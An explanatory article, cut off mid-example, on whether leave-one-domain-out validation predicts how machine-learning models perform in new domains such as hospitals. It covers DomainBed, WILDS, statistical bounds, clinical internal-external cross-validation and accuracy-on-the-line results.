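# Does leave-one-domain-out validation predict how models behave after deployment?

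## What leave-one-domain-out validation is

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests a machine-learning model on data from a source that was not used in its training. Suppose a company builds a classifier that detects tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. The company has labelled images from four hospitals and wants to use the classifier at a fifth, which stains its slides a little differently and uses another scanner. It has no images from the fifth hospital, so it can't test the classifier on them. But it can simulate the move to a new hospital by training on images from three of its four hospitals, testing on images from the fourth, and repeating this until each hospital has been left out of training once.

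Each hospital in this story is a *domain*, a source or setting of data with its own distribution of examples. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X (here, images) and labels Y (tumour or no tumour). Two hospitals can therefore differ in what their images look like, in how often tumours occur, or in how images relate to labels. A *distribution shift* is any such difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Domain generalization* means training a model on several domains to perform well on one outside the training set. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to a 2011 paper by Gilles Blanchard and colleagues on software that sorts the cells in blood samples. A classifier trained on past patients worked poorly on new ones, and nobody could label fresh data for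 every new patient.

In *ordinary validation*, the company sets aside, say, a random fifth of the images from each of its four hospitals, trains once on the rest, and tests on the images it set aside. This measures *in-distribution accuracy*, or accuracy on new examples from the training domains. *Out-of-distribution accuracy*, which is what matters to the fifth hospital, is accuracy on other domains.

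A model can do well on new data from the sources it was trained on and worse on data from a new source. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) identified one reason in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A separate network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so a network could use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)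 The network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The Indiana figure is rough because it rests on only 39 pneumonia cases. But when the researchers resampled the training data so that both sources had the same rate of pneumonia, they could no longer detect a drop in Indiana.

Here, the look of a hospital's X-rays was a *spurious correlation*, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training domains but not reliably elsewhere. Ordinary validation can't expose one, because the feature works just as well on the images set aside for validation as on those used for training.

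### The procedure, step by step

With K domains in hand, it goes like this:

1. Fix a training recipe, including the architecture and the *hyperparameters* (settings such as the learning rate, which the engineer chooses before training starts).
2. Put one domain aside entirely and train on the other K − 1.
3. Test the resulting model on the domain put aside, and write down its score.
4. Do the same for every other domain, starting from scratch each time.
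5. Average the K scores, or keep them as a list.
6. Train the final model with the same recipe on all K domains.

Medical statisticians call the same procedure *internal-external cross-validation*, as in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. Other papers speak of leaving out a centre, a source or a hospital. A domain can also be a dataset, as in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which applies the procedure to classifiers that screen prompts sent to language models and treats each dataset of prompts as a domain.

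Nobody has tested the model from step 6, which goes to the fifth hospital. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, advises building the final model on all patients, which is sensible because leaving out a hospital would waste its data. With this approach, the score measures the training procedure rather than the finished model. If anything, the score should be slightly pessimistic, because each tested model was trained on one domain fewer than the final model.

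The average in step 5 also hides how much the scores differ between domains. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* held out each of seven hospitals in Sichuan, China, in turn to test a model that identifies respiratory infections. It was scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The average was 0.107. Scores were poor everywhere, but they ranged from 0.049 at the worst hospital to 0.140 at the best, nearly a threefold difference. Someone about to install the model at an eighth hospital would want to see that spread. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of heart-risk models, says researchers should at least inspect the differences between centres.

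### Choosing a model and estimating its performance

People use the leave-one-domain-out score for model selection and estimation. In *model selection*, the company computes the score for each of, say, twenty hyperparameter settings and keeps the setting with the best score. Choosing among architectures, or among checkpoints saved during training, is also model selection. In *estimation*, the company uses the score to give the fifth hospital a figure for the model's expected performance there.

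Trouble starts when one score does both. Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the true accuracies of n settings and m₁, …, mₙ their validation scores, each of them right on average. The best of the scores is still too high on average:

E[max(m₁, …, mₙ)] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₙ)

The top validation score reflects both how good the setting is and luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new data. If twenty settings were all 80% accurate and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would average about 83.7%. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* compares this to running many hypothesis tests and reporting the most striking one. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested the effect on artificial data whose two classes did not differ, so no classifier could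 beat guessing. The error rate was still too low when it was estimated with the same cross-validation used to tune the classifier.

The remedy is to nest one loop inside another. For the company with hospitals A, B, C and D:

1. Put D aside as the outer test domain.
2. For each of the twenty settings, train on two of A, B and C and test on the third, in all three ways. Average the three scores.
3. Take the setting with the best average, retrain it on A, B and C together, and test it once on D.
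4. Repeat with A, B and C as the outer test domain. The average of the four outer scores is the estimate.

The model tested on D was chosen without using anything from D. Each outer round takes 3 × 20 + 1 = 61 training runs, so the full estimate takes 244. Choosing and fitting the model that the company deploys (twenty settings over all four hospitals, then one last fit) takes another 81. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) uses this nested design. A researcher can keep D out of every training run and still invent the *rule* for choosing settings after seeing which rules did well on D. To prevent this, Zaveri developed a rule on two image benchmarks and froze it before testing it on two others.

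Leave-one-domain-out validation is nested when hyperparameters are tuned within each round, and this inner loop doesn't have to hold out domains. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* divided Norwegian patients into five groups (the four regional health authorities, plus the private hospitals). In each of five rounds, it developed its models on four groups, tuning hyperparameters afresh, and tested them on the remaining group.

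This causes some confusion over names. *DSP-Reg* (2026), which proposes a new training method, describes its evaluation as "leave-one-domain-out", but that is true only of the outer loop, which measures final accuracy. The inner loop, which picks the model, uses ordinary validation. Many papers on domain generalization follow the same pattern, so the phrase in a methods section often describes only how final accuracy was measured.

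### DomainBed: three ways to choose, seven image datasets

That pattern comes from DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built it because papers in the field compared results even though they chose their models in different ways or did not explain how. DomainBed holds out each domain in turn for testing and tries twenty random hyperparameter settings per training method. It then picks among the twenty in three ways.

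*Ordinary validation*, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call training-domain validation, pools the examples set aside from every training domain and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* picks the setting with the best average over held-out training domains, then retrains the model on all of them. This assumes that training and test domains are drawn from one larger *domain population*. *Selection on the test domain*, or the "oracle", picks the setting that does best on labelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow one test-domain evaluation per setting, twenty in all, and no early stopping. They do not accept the oracle as a valid way to benchmark, because the company has no labelled images from the fifth hospital, but it indicates how much a better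 selection method might improve accuracy. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activity from body-worn and similar sensors, reports that most studies in that field use ordinary validation.

The original release of DomainBed compared nine training methods. The plainest is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which minimizes the average error over all training examples and pays no attention to which domain an example came from. The other eight all try to do something cleverer with the domains. The datasets are these:

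| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 2 | 3 | How often colour agrees with the label |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | 6 | Angle of the digit, from 0° to 75° |
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 | Style: art, cartoon, photo, sketch |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | 4 | Which photo collection the image came from |
| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | 4 | Style: art, clip art, product shot, real-world photo |
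| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | 4 | Location of the wildlife camera |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | 6 | Style, from photographs to quick line drawings |

Most of these differences are in appearance. In PACS, for example, a sketch of a giraffe has the same label as a photograph of one. The VLCS collections are all photographs, but *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) notes that one collection centres on single objects while the other three show whole scenes.

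Colored MNIST differs from the other datasets because the relationship between image and label changes from one domain to another. It uses the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, and labels each by whether it is below five. The designers then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that judges by shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour agrees with the label in 10% of images in one domain, 20% in another and 90% in the third. A model trained on the first two domains does best by predicting the opposite of the label that the colour indicates, which is right about 85% of the time. In the third domain that rule is right only 10% of the time, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured an accuracy of 10.0% for ERM there.

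Only Terra Incognita looks much like a real deployment, where someone installs a new camera and wants the existing model to work on its images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would simply collect and label some, and they suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic domains.

### WILDS: fixed splits from real applications

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets from applications in which people already struggle with distribution shift. The tasks include identifying the animal in a wildlife photo (323 cameras), finding tumours in tissue images (5 hospitals), predicting how molecules behave in lab tests (120,084 molecular scaffolds, which are families of similar structure), completing Python code (8,421 repositories) and estimating wealth from satellite images (23 countries). In nine of the ten datasets, the test data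 come at least partly from domains or time periods missing from the training set. The tenth, on toxic online comments, tests how well a model does on groups that are present but rare in the training set.

WILDS uses fixed splits instead of rotating the held-out domain. Each dataset has one set of domains for training, usually another for validation, and another for the final test. This loses little with hundreds or thousands of domains, because each set already averages over many of them. With only five hospitals, though, a fixed split is like running one round of the rotation, and the result depends a lot on which hospitals are used for training, validation and testing.

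The reported gaps were large. On wildlife photos, ERM scored a macro F1 of 47.0 (out of 100) on cameras from the training set and 31.0 on new ones. Accuracy on new domains fell from 93.2% to 70.3% for tumour images, and from 75.4% to 67.9% for method and class names in Python code. These figures come from 2020 networks and don't indicate what a current model would score. They also don't show how often a change of domain does harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had large drops and left out several in which a real shift had made little difference. They did check that the new domains weren't just harder. When they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the drop came from having no training data from that hospital.

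### Three things "predict" can mean

A validation score might predict the *level* of performance in use, so that a classifier that scores 85% on held-out hospitals scores about 85% at the next one. It might predict only the *ranking* of models, so that the classifier that did better on held-out hospitals also does better at the new one, even if both scores change. Or it might signal a *particular failure*, such as a network that has learned to recognize hospitals. A buyer deciding whether to install a classifier at all needs to know the level, while the ranking is enough for an engineer choosing between two candidates.

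These differ in practice, as three of the WILDS datasets show. Each cell below gives a method's score on the held-out validation domains, then its score on the test domains. The three methods other than ERM use the domain labels. CORAL pushes the model's internal features to have the same statistics in every domain, IRM penalizes features that would need a different classifier in each domain, and Group DRO concentrates on whichever training domain the model is doing worst on.

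| Method | Tumour images (accuracy, %) | Cell images (accuracy, %) | Molecules (average precision, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9, then 70.3 | 19.4, then 29.9 | 27.8, then 27.2 |
| CORAL | 86.2, then 59.5 | 18.5, then 28.4 | 18.4, then 17.9 |
| IRM | 86.2, then 64.2 | 5.6, then 8.2 | 15.8, then 15.6 |
| Group DRO | 85.5, then 68.4 | 15.2, then 23.0 | 23.1, then 22.4 |

For the molecules, validation predicted the methods' scores to within a point and ranked them correctly. For the cell images (where a domain is a batch of laboratory experiments), validation also ranked the four methods correctly, but its score for ERM was off by ten points because the validation batches held a larger share of a cell type on which the models perform poorly. For the tumour images, validation predicted neither the scores nor the ranking. Every method did far worse at the fifth hospital than at the fourth,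 and the order reversed.

That last reversal deserves some caution because the four validation scores lie within 1.3 points of one another. That is hardly more than the noise between training runs, so validation had not really ranked the methods. The drop in scores from validation to test is harder to dismiss. Part of it comes from Koh and colleagues stopping each training run when it scored best on the fourth hospital, which inflates that score as described above. Another part comes from their choice of test hospital, whose images looked most unlike the rest.

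Testing on the fourth hospital did give some warning of failure. ERM's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 84.9% there, enough to show that the classifier depended on something that varies between hospitals. The drop alone doesn't identify the cause, and Zech and colleagues needed extra experiments to trace the drop in their study to the shortcut. Leave-one-domain-out validation can also miss a failure entirely if its cause doesn't vary enough among the available domains. In Colored MNIST, when the third domain is hidden for testing, validation can use only the other two, and the same rule for predicting the label from the colour works in both. ERM scored 10.0% in the third domain whether Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings by ordinary validation or by leaving domains out.

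## The case that held-out domains forecast the next one

People who trust leave-one-domain-out scores assume that the next domain is an independent random draw from the same population as the domains they already have. Colored MNIST breaks this assumption because its third domain was chosen to contradict the first two. If the assumption holds, a company with data from four hospitals has a tiny sample, but ordinary statistics applies to it, as it would to a poll of four people.

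The assumption is that a hospital is drawn at random from the population of hospitals, and images are then drawn at random from that hospital. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) credit this model to Baxter (1997, 2000) in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) sort blood cells and treat each patient as a domain. Measurements differ between patients, but in all of them lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) tend to be low on one measurement and high on another. Because of this regularity, they find it reasonable to suppose that one distribution underlies all the patients.

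The assumption puts almost no limit on how domains may differ. What it restricts is how the next hospital arises.

### Why the average is right on average

Write R(j) for the expected error, on a new domain, of a model trained on j domains, where all j + 1 domains are independent draws from the population. Let eₖ be the error on domain k of the model trained on the other K − 1. In that round, the training domains and the held-out domain are together K independent draws, which is exactly the situation that defines R(K − 1). So E[eₖ] = R(K − 1) for every k, and

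E[(e₁ + … + e_K) / K] = R(K − 1)

The rounds overlap heavily in their training data, but that doesn't matter here, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent. Geras and Sutton (2013) make this argument in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, then apply it to ordinary validation, where the average estimates error on sources the model has already seen.

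"Unbiased" means only that if many companies each drew four hospitals at random and computed the score, their scores would average out to the right number. Any one company's score could still be far off.

The score also estimates R(K − 1), not the R(K) of the model that the company deploys, so it is slightly pessimistic if an extra domain helps. The gap is probably larger between three hospitals and four than between 99 and 100. In ordinary cross-validation, an engineer can shrink the equivalent gap by using more and smaller folds. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, point out that this doesn't work when each fold is a whole source, because more folds would require more sources. If the extra hospital labels its images carelessly, adding it could make the model worse, and the score would then be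 optimistic.

A score also becomes optimistic when the company uses it to pick the best of twenty settings, because the winner was partly lucky. This luck shrinks as K grows. Difficulty that all the settings share doesn't affect the comparison, since a hard hospital lowers every setting's score. The luck comes from hospitals that happen to suit one setting and not another. If this effect has a standard deviation of four points per hospital, averaging over four hospitals leaves a standard deviation of two points in each setting's score, and the best of twenty equally good settings will look about 3.7 points better than it is. With a hundred hospitals, the excess would be about 0.7 points.

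So the two biases are in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The nested procedure removes the optimistic bias by treating tuning as part of the training recipe. The derivation above still holds because it does not depend on the recipe.

Leinonen and colleagues tested leave-one-source-out validation on 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set aside each source in turn, estimated performance from the other four, and compared the estimate with the model's actual AUC on the source they had set aside. Across four kinds of classifier, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC (averaged over diagnoses) by 0.04 to 0.11. The leave-one-source-out estimates were off by at most 0.03 on average.

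That near-zero average is weaker evidence than it looks. Every source served equally often as the test source and as a validation source, so the design makes differences in difficulty almost cancel out. The average therefore mostly reflects the difference between training on three sources and training on four. It shows that training on one fewer source made the estimate only slightly pessimistic in this case, but not how accurate the estimate would be for a sixth source unlike the other five.

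### Counting domains instead of examples

Suppose the company's classifier averages 85% accuracy over its four held-out hospitals, with 10,000 images from each. If the 40,000 images were independent draws from one pool, the standard error would be 0.18 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from about 84.6% to 85.4%. But images from one hospital share its scanner, stain and patients, so if the classifier is less accurate with that stain, the problem affects all 10,000 images.

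Let t² be the variance of true accuracy between hospitals, and s² the variance of a single image's result within a hospital. With n images from each of K hospitals, and ignoring for now that the rounds share training data, the variance of the average score is

t²/K + s²/(nK)

Adding images shrinks only the second term, which is already negligible at n = 10,000. That leaves t²/K, so for this purpose the sample size is the number of hospitals. With four hospitals, if t is six points, the standard error of the average is 6/√4 = 3 points, about seventeen times the naive figure.

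This is still only the uncertainty about the *average* hospital, and the buyer at the fifth hospital wants to know about that one. Its accuracy has a variance of t² around the population average, and the company's estimate of that average has a variance of t²/K. The fifth hospital is independent of the other four, so the variances add:

t² + t²/K = t²(1 + 1/K)

For four hospitals, that is a standard deviation of 6.7 points. With a hundred hospitals, the company would know the average to within about 0.6 points, but the next hospital's result would still vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. Past a certain point, collecting more domains barely narrows the forecast for a single new one, though it does help the company estimate how wide the forecast has to be.

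In practice the company doesn't know t either, and has to estimate it from four scores. If hospitals' accuracies follow a normal distribution and the estimate is six points, the 95% interval for the fifth hospital is 85 ± 21, which runs from 64% to above 100%.

In the ECG study, ordinary cross-validation overestimated one neural network's AUC by 0.11 on average, and leaving sources out removed nearly all of that bias. Yet the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, because the network's performance differed so much between sources. Across the four classifiers and two ways of averaging AUC, leaving sources out had the smaller typical error in all eight comparisons and the larger spread in seven. Some of the extra spread comes from rotating which source is set aside, because the remaining four look easier than usual when that source is a hard one.

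The formulas above also treat the K scores as independent, and they aren't quite. With four hospitals, any two rounds have two of their three training hospitals in common. If v is the variance of one round's score and γ is the covariance between two rounds, the variance of the average is really

v/K + γ(K − 1)/K

When γ is positive, the average is less precise than t²/K suggests. Estimating γ would allow a correction, but Geras and Sutton prove that no unbiased estimator of the average's variance exists. Roughly, the expected product of two rounds' errors is their covariance plus the product of their means, and a single dataset offers no general way to separate the two terms. They also found that variance estimators borrowed from ordinary cross-validation do very badly here, and that some would stay wrong even with infinite data. They propose new estimators, which are also biased but came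 much closer on a collection of real texts.

### If every tested domain passes

Often a buyer doesn't need the accuracy itself, only whether it clears some bar, say 80%. Suppose a share p of all hospitals in the population would fall below the bar. The chance that K independently drawn hospitals all clear it is (1 − p)^K. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the share that would fail:

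p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

Passes at five out of five hospitals rule out only failure rates above 45%. If the model would fail at more than 45% of hospitals, it would pass at all five less than one time in twenty.

If the K tested hospitals and the next one are all random draws, and no two have the same score, each is equally likely to be the worst. The next hospital therefore does worse than every tested one with probability 1/(K + 1).

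| Domains tested, all passing | 95% upper bound on share of domains that would fail | Chance that the next is worse than all tested |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

Most of the DomainBed datasets have four domains. Even a perfect record on four is compatible with half the population failing.

These are shares of domains, so a clinic with 200 patients a year counts as much as a teaching hospital with 20,000. The share of patients affected could be quite different. The calculation also assumes that each pass reflects real performance, but a hospital that contributed only forty images might have passed by luck.

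A harder problem is that the formulas are exact only for a single finished model tested on K domains that were not used to train it. The fixed splits in WILDS meet this condition, but leave-one-domain-out validation never tests the model that the company ships. Applying the formulas to that model assumes that it behaves much like the K tested models. This is plausible with fifty domains, when each tested model lacks only a fiftieth of them, but hard to believe with three, when each has been trained on only two. The company could make the formulas exact by permanently setting some hospitals aside for testing, but with only four hospitals it would lose a good part of its training data.

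### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theorists start from the same domain population and ask how far a model's average error on its *training* domains can lie from its expected error on a new one. Blanchard and colleagues proved a bound in 2011 for a method that reads the new patient's unlabelled cells before classifying them. With N patients and n cells from each, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

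a·((log N + log(1/δ))/n)^(α/2) + b/√N + c·√(log(1/δ)/N)

where α is between 0 and 1, and a, b and c depend on the loss and on how flexible the classifier is allowed to be. Measuring more cells per patient shrinks the first term and leaves the other two alone, which is the point about sample size again. If both N and n grow, the method's error approaches the best achievable by any rule of its kind.

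Blanchard and colleagues also tried the method on 35 patients, training it on ten and testing it on the other 25. It misclassified 2.29% of the new patients' cells, barely better than the 2.32% for a plain classifier trained on the pooled cells of all ten training patients. The plain classifier misclassified only 1.41% of cells held back from those ten patients, so ordinary validation would have understated its error on new patients by about 39%.

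Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound that covers many more kinds of model, including neural networks. For n domains with m examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1 that doesn't change too sharply, they show that with probability at least 1 − 2δ every model f in a class F satisfies

new-domain error ≤ training error + 2R_mn(F) + 2R_n(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

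R(F) is *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the models in F can fit random noise. A class of models that can fit anything can also fit the quirks of its training domains. In the usual bound for a single domain, complexity enters only through a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. This bound adds a second complexity term that shrinks as the number of domains grows, and there are usually far fewer domains than examples. Overfitting is therefore a bigger danger when the target is a new domain, and Li and colleagues conclude that the best model for a new domain should be simpler than the best model for the old ones.

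They tested this with linear classifiers on fixed image features, where a single number controls complexity. On all six datasets, the setting that did best on new domains was simpler than the one that did best on familiar domains. They therefore recommend training by regularized ERM (plain training plus a penalty on complexity) and choosing the strength of the penalty by leave-one-domain-out validation.

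The bound is too loose, though, to give a useful numerical guarantee at realistic numbers of domains. With δ = 0.05, its last term alone is 4.07/√n, which is more than 1 for any n below 17. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound then rules out nothing. Getting that term down to 0.05 would take over 6,600 domains. Much of this looseness comes from covering every model in the class at once, including whichever one training picks. A single finished model tested on fresh domains doesn't need that coverage. With 59 fresh domains, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, puts the model's expected error at most 0.16 above its average test error with 95% confidence, whereas the last term of the bound by Li and colleagues would add 0.53. This difference is a decent argument for holding domains out instead of reasoning from training error.

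Li and colleagues also bound the error in bad domains, using an inequality that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. In at least 95% of domains, the error is no more than √19 ≈ 4.4 standard deviations above the average. For a classifier with 15% average error and a standard deviation of six points, that limit is about 41%. If accuracies were normally distributed, it would be about 25%. They argue that the model complexity that is best for the average domain should also be best for the bad ones, so one validation score can be used to choose it for both. Their proof replaces the unknown variance between domains with an upper limit that depends only on the average error. Two models with the same average and very different spreads therefore get the same worst-case bound, so the theorem can't show that the spread is safe to ignore. Their experiments do support the advice, since the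 best complexity for the worst held-out domain was close to the best for the average one.

### Internal-external cross-validation in medicine

Medical statisticians used the procedure because they had data from several centres or studies and wanted to know whether a risk model would work elsewhere. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* traces internal-external cross-validation to Royston and colleagues, and says Debray and colleagues later extended it.

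The main alternative to internal-external cross-validation is to develop the model at some centres and test it once at the others, which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls less efficient and less informative. Internal-external cross-validation holds out each centre in turn, so every centre gets its own score and all of them can contribute to the final model, including those a single split would reserve for testing. Researchers need the separate scores to estimate t.

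Clinical researchers usually want to know a model's discrimination and calibration at each held-out centre. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients by risk, which AUC measures. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. A model can rank patients well in a new hospital and still overstate everyone's risk if the event is rarer there. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* recommends combining the calibration results from all the rounds in a meta-analysis, the technique used to pool separate trials of one drug.

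*An Electronic Medical Record–Based Prognostic Model for Inpatient Falls* is a typical use of internal-external cross-validation. Following the advice of the biostatisticians Steyerberg and Harrell, it applied the method to records from five hospitals to report the performance of a model built on all the data. Even if such a model met its target at all five hospitals, it could still fail at 45% of others, according to the table above.

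Larger collections exist. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for authors, describes how Takada and colleagues compared ways of predicting heart failure using data on 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England. If a model met some performance threshold in all 225, the same formula would put the share of similar practices where it fails below 1.3%. The statistical case is strong at that scale, but it is still unclear which practices count as similar.

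### Forecast intervals for a new domain

Economists have the same difficulty with models of human behaviour, which they fit to one group of people and apply to another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, work out an interval for the error in a new domain that needs no normal distribution and no assumption about the model. From n domains, they train on r of them and test on one other, for every possible choice, and pool all the errors. Let q be the error that a share τ of the pool does not exceed. If the domains are independent draws, then for a model trained on r of them at random,

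P(error in the new domain ≤ q) ≥ τ(n − r)/(n + 1)

The fraction (n − r)/(n + 1) comes from counting the ways to pick r + 1 domains, r to train on and one to test on, from the n old domains and the new one. This share of the picks leaves out the new domain, so the errors from those picks are already in the pool. The theorem requires no assumptions about the errors from the remaining picks, which include the new domain.

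Leave-one-domain-out validation is the case r = n − 1, where the fraction falls to 1/(n + 1). With four hospitals, the guaranteed probability is at most 20%. The true probability could be much higher, since the upper limit that Andrews and colleagues also prove is close to 100% in this case. An engineer who wants a firm guarantee has to train on fewer domains. If they train on one domain at a time, they need 39 domains to reach 95%, and the guarantee then applies only to models trained on a single domain, which nobody with 39 domains would deploy.

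Andrews and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which people state the sure sum they would accept in place of a gamble. They trained on one of 44 groups of subjects at a time. When they tested within the same group, two flexible machine-learning methods beat the standard economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. The order changed when they tested on new groups. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods reached when fitted directly to the new group. The 81% forecast interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model with four adjustable numbers, and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Ordinary validation had slightly favoured the random forest, even though its errors on new groups were sometimes much larger.

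Andrews and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with a toy case. Suppose the only training example is a coin flip between $10 and nothing, which someone values at $3. A decision tree trained on it predicts $3 for every gamble, while an economic model estimates how much the person dislikes risk. For a gamble that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11, the economic model predicts about $10.80 and the tree still predicts $3. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 30 groups that had faced almost the same gambles, the methods' intervals for raw error were indistinguishable. The flexible methods did badly only when new domains contained new kinds of input.

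Other statisticians attach the guarantee to each prediction instead of to the model's overall error. *Conformal prediction* outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The usual version requires new examples to be interchangeable with old ones. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) extends it to a new subject drawn from the same population of subjects, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends it to a new group for which a few observations are available. The 90% is normally an average over groups, so coverage of 95% at nine hospitals and 45% at a tenth would satisfy it. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a stricter guarantee that limits such uneven coverage when each group consists of repeated measurements, but the sets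 are wider when the underlying model is poorly calibrated.

The forecast depends on what counts as a domain. Of the 44 groups in the gambling data, 30 came from a single paper that ran its study in many countries. If each group is a domain, the results support a forecast about further groups, many of them from papers like that one. For a forecast about the next paper, the sample is 14 papers, and the interval's guaranteed coverage drops from 81% to 65%. Andrews and colleagues also ran the analysis with each paper as a domain, and the flexible methods still transferred worse.

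They also consider a new domain that comes from a different population, as it would if researchers had run their experiments only at convenient sites. Suppose each kind of domain is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common in deployment as in the data. If the interval is widened to allow for every such mismatch, it will cover the new domain's result with probability at least τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²). For 44 domains, training on one at a time with τ = 0.95, that is 91% when the populations match, 85% when Γ is 2 and 59% when Γ is 5. Γ can't be estimated from the tested domains, so the forecaster has to choose it using knowledge of where the model will be deployed.

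## The case that ordinary validation already tells as much

Leaving out each hospital in turn multiplies the amount of training and, with only four hospitals, produces a noisy score. An engineer who only wants to pick the best of several models may not need to do this. In many experiments, the models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data, and ordinary validation measures performance on familiar data precisely and with less computation. If that pattern is general, holding out whole domains does little to improve the choice of model.

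### Accuracy on the line

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether a decade of tuning against the same test images had inflated the scores of image classifiers. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), copying the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Newer models also tended to lose less accuracy than older ones, whereas the newest should have lost the most if tuning had merely fitted the old test images.

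*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) extended this to 204 ImageNet models and other kinds of new images. The paper measured fit by R², the share of variation in new-domain accuracy that a straight line explains. R² was 1.00 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set, 0.95 for ObjectNet (household objects in varied poses and scenes), and 0.95 and 0.83 for frames from two video collections.

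Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to deep networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data from a different distribution.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
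| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Same objects on new background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photos, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy. This matters for model selection because engineers usually choose among hyperparameters and checkpoints.

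### Reading a prediction off the line

The fit is tightest after a *probit transform*, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies otherwise bunch up. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy is the z that gives that share, written Φ⁻¹, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

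For the rebuilt ImageNet test set, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, report a slope a of 0.946 and an offset b of −0.309. Take ResNet-152, a widely used network that scored 78.3% on the original test set:

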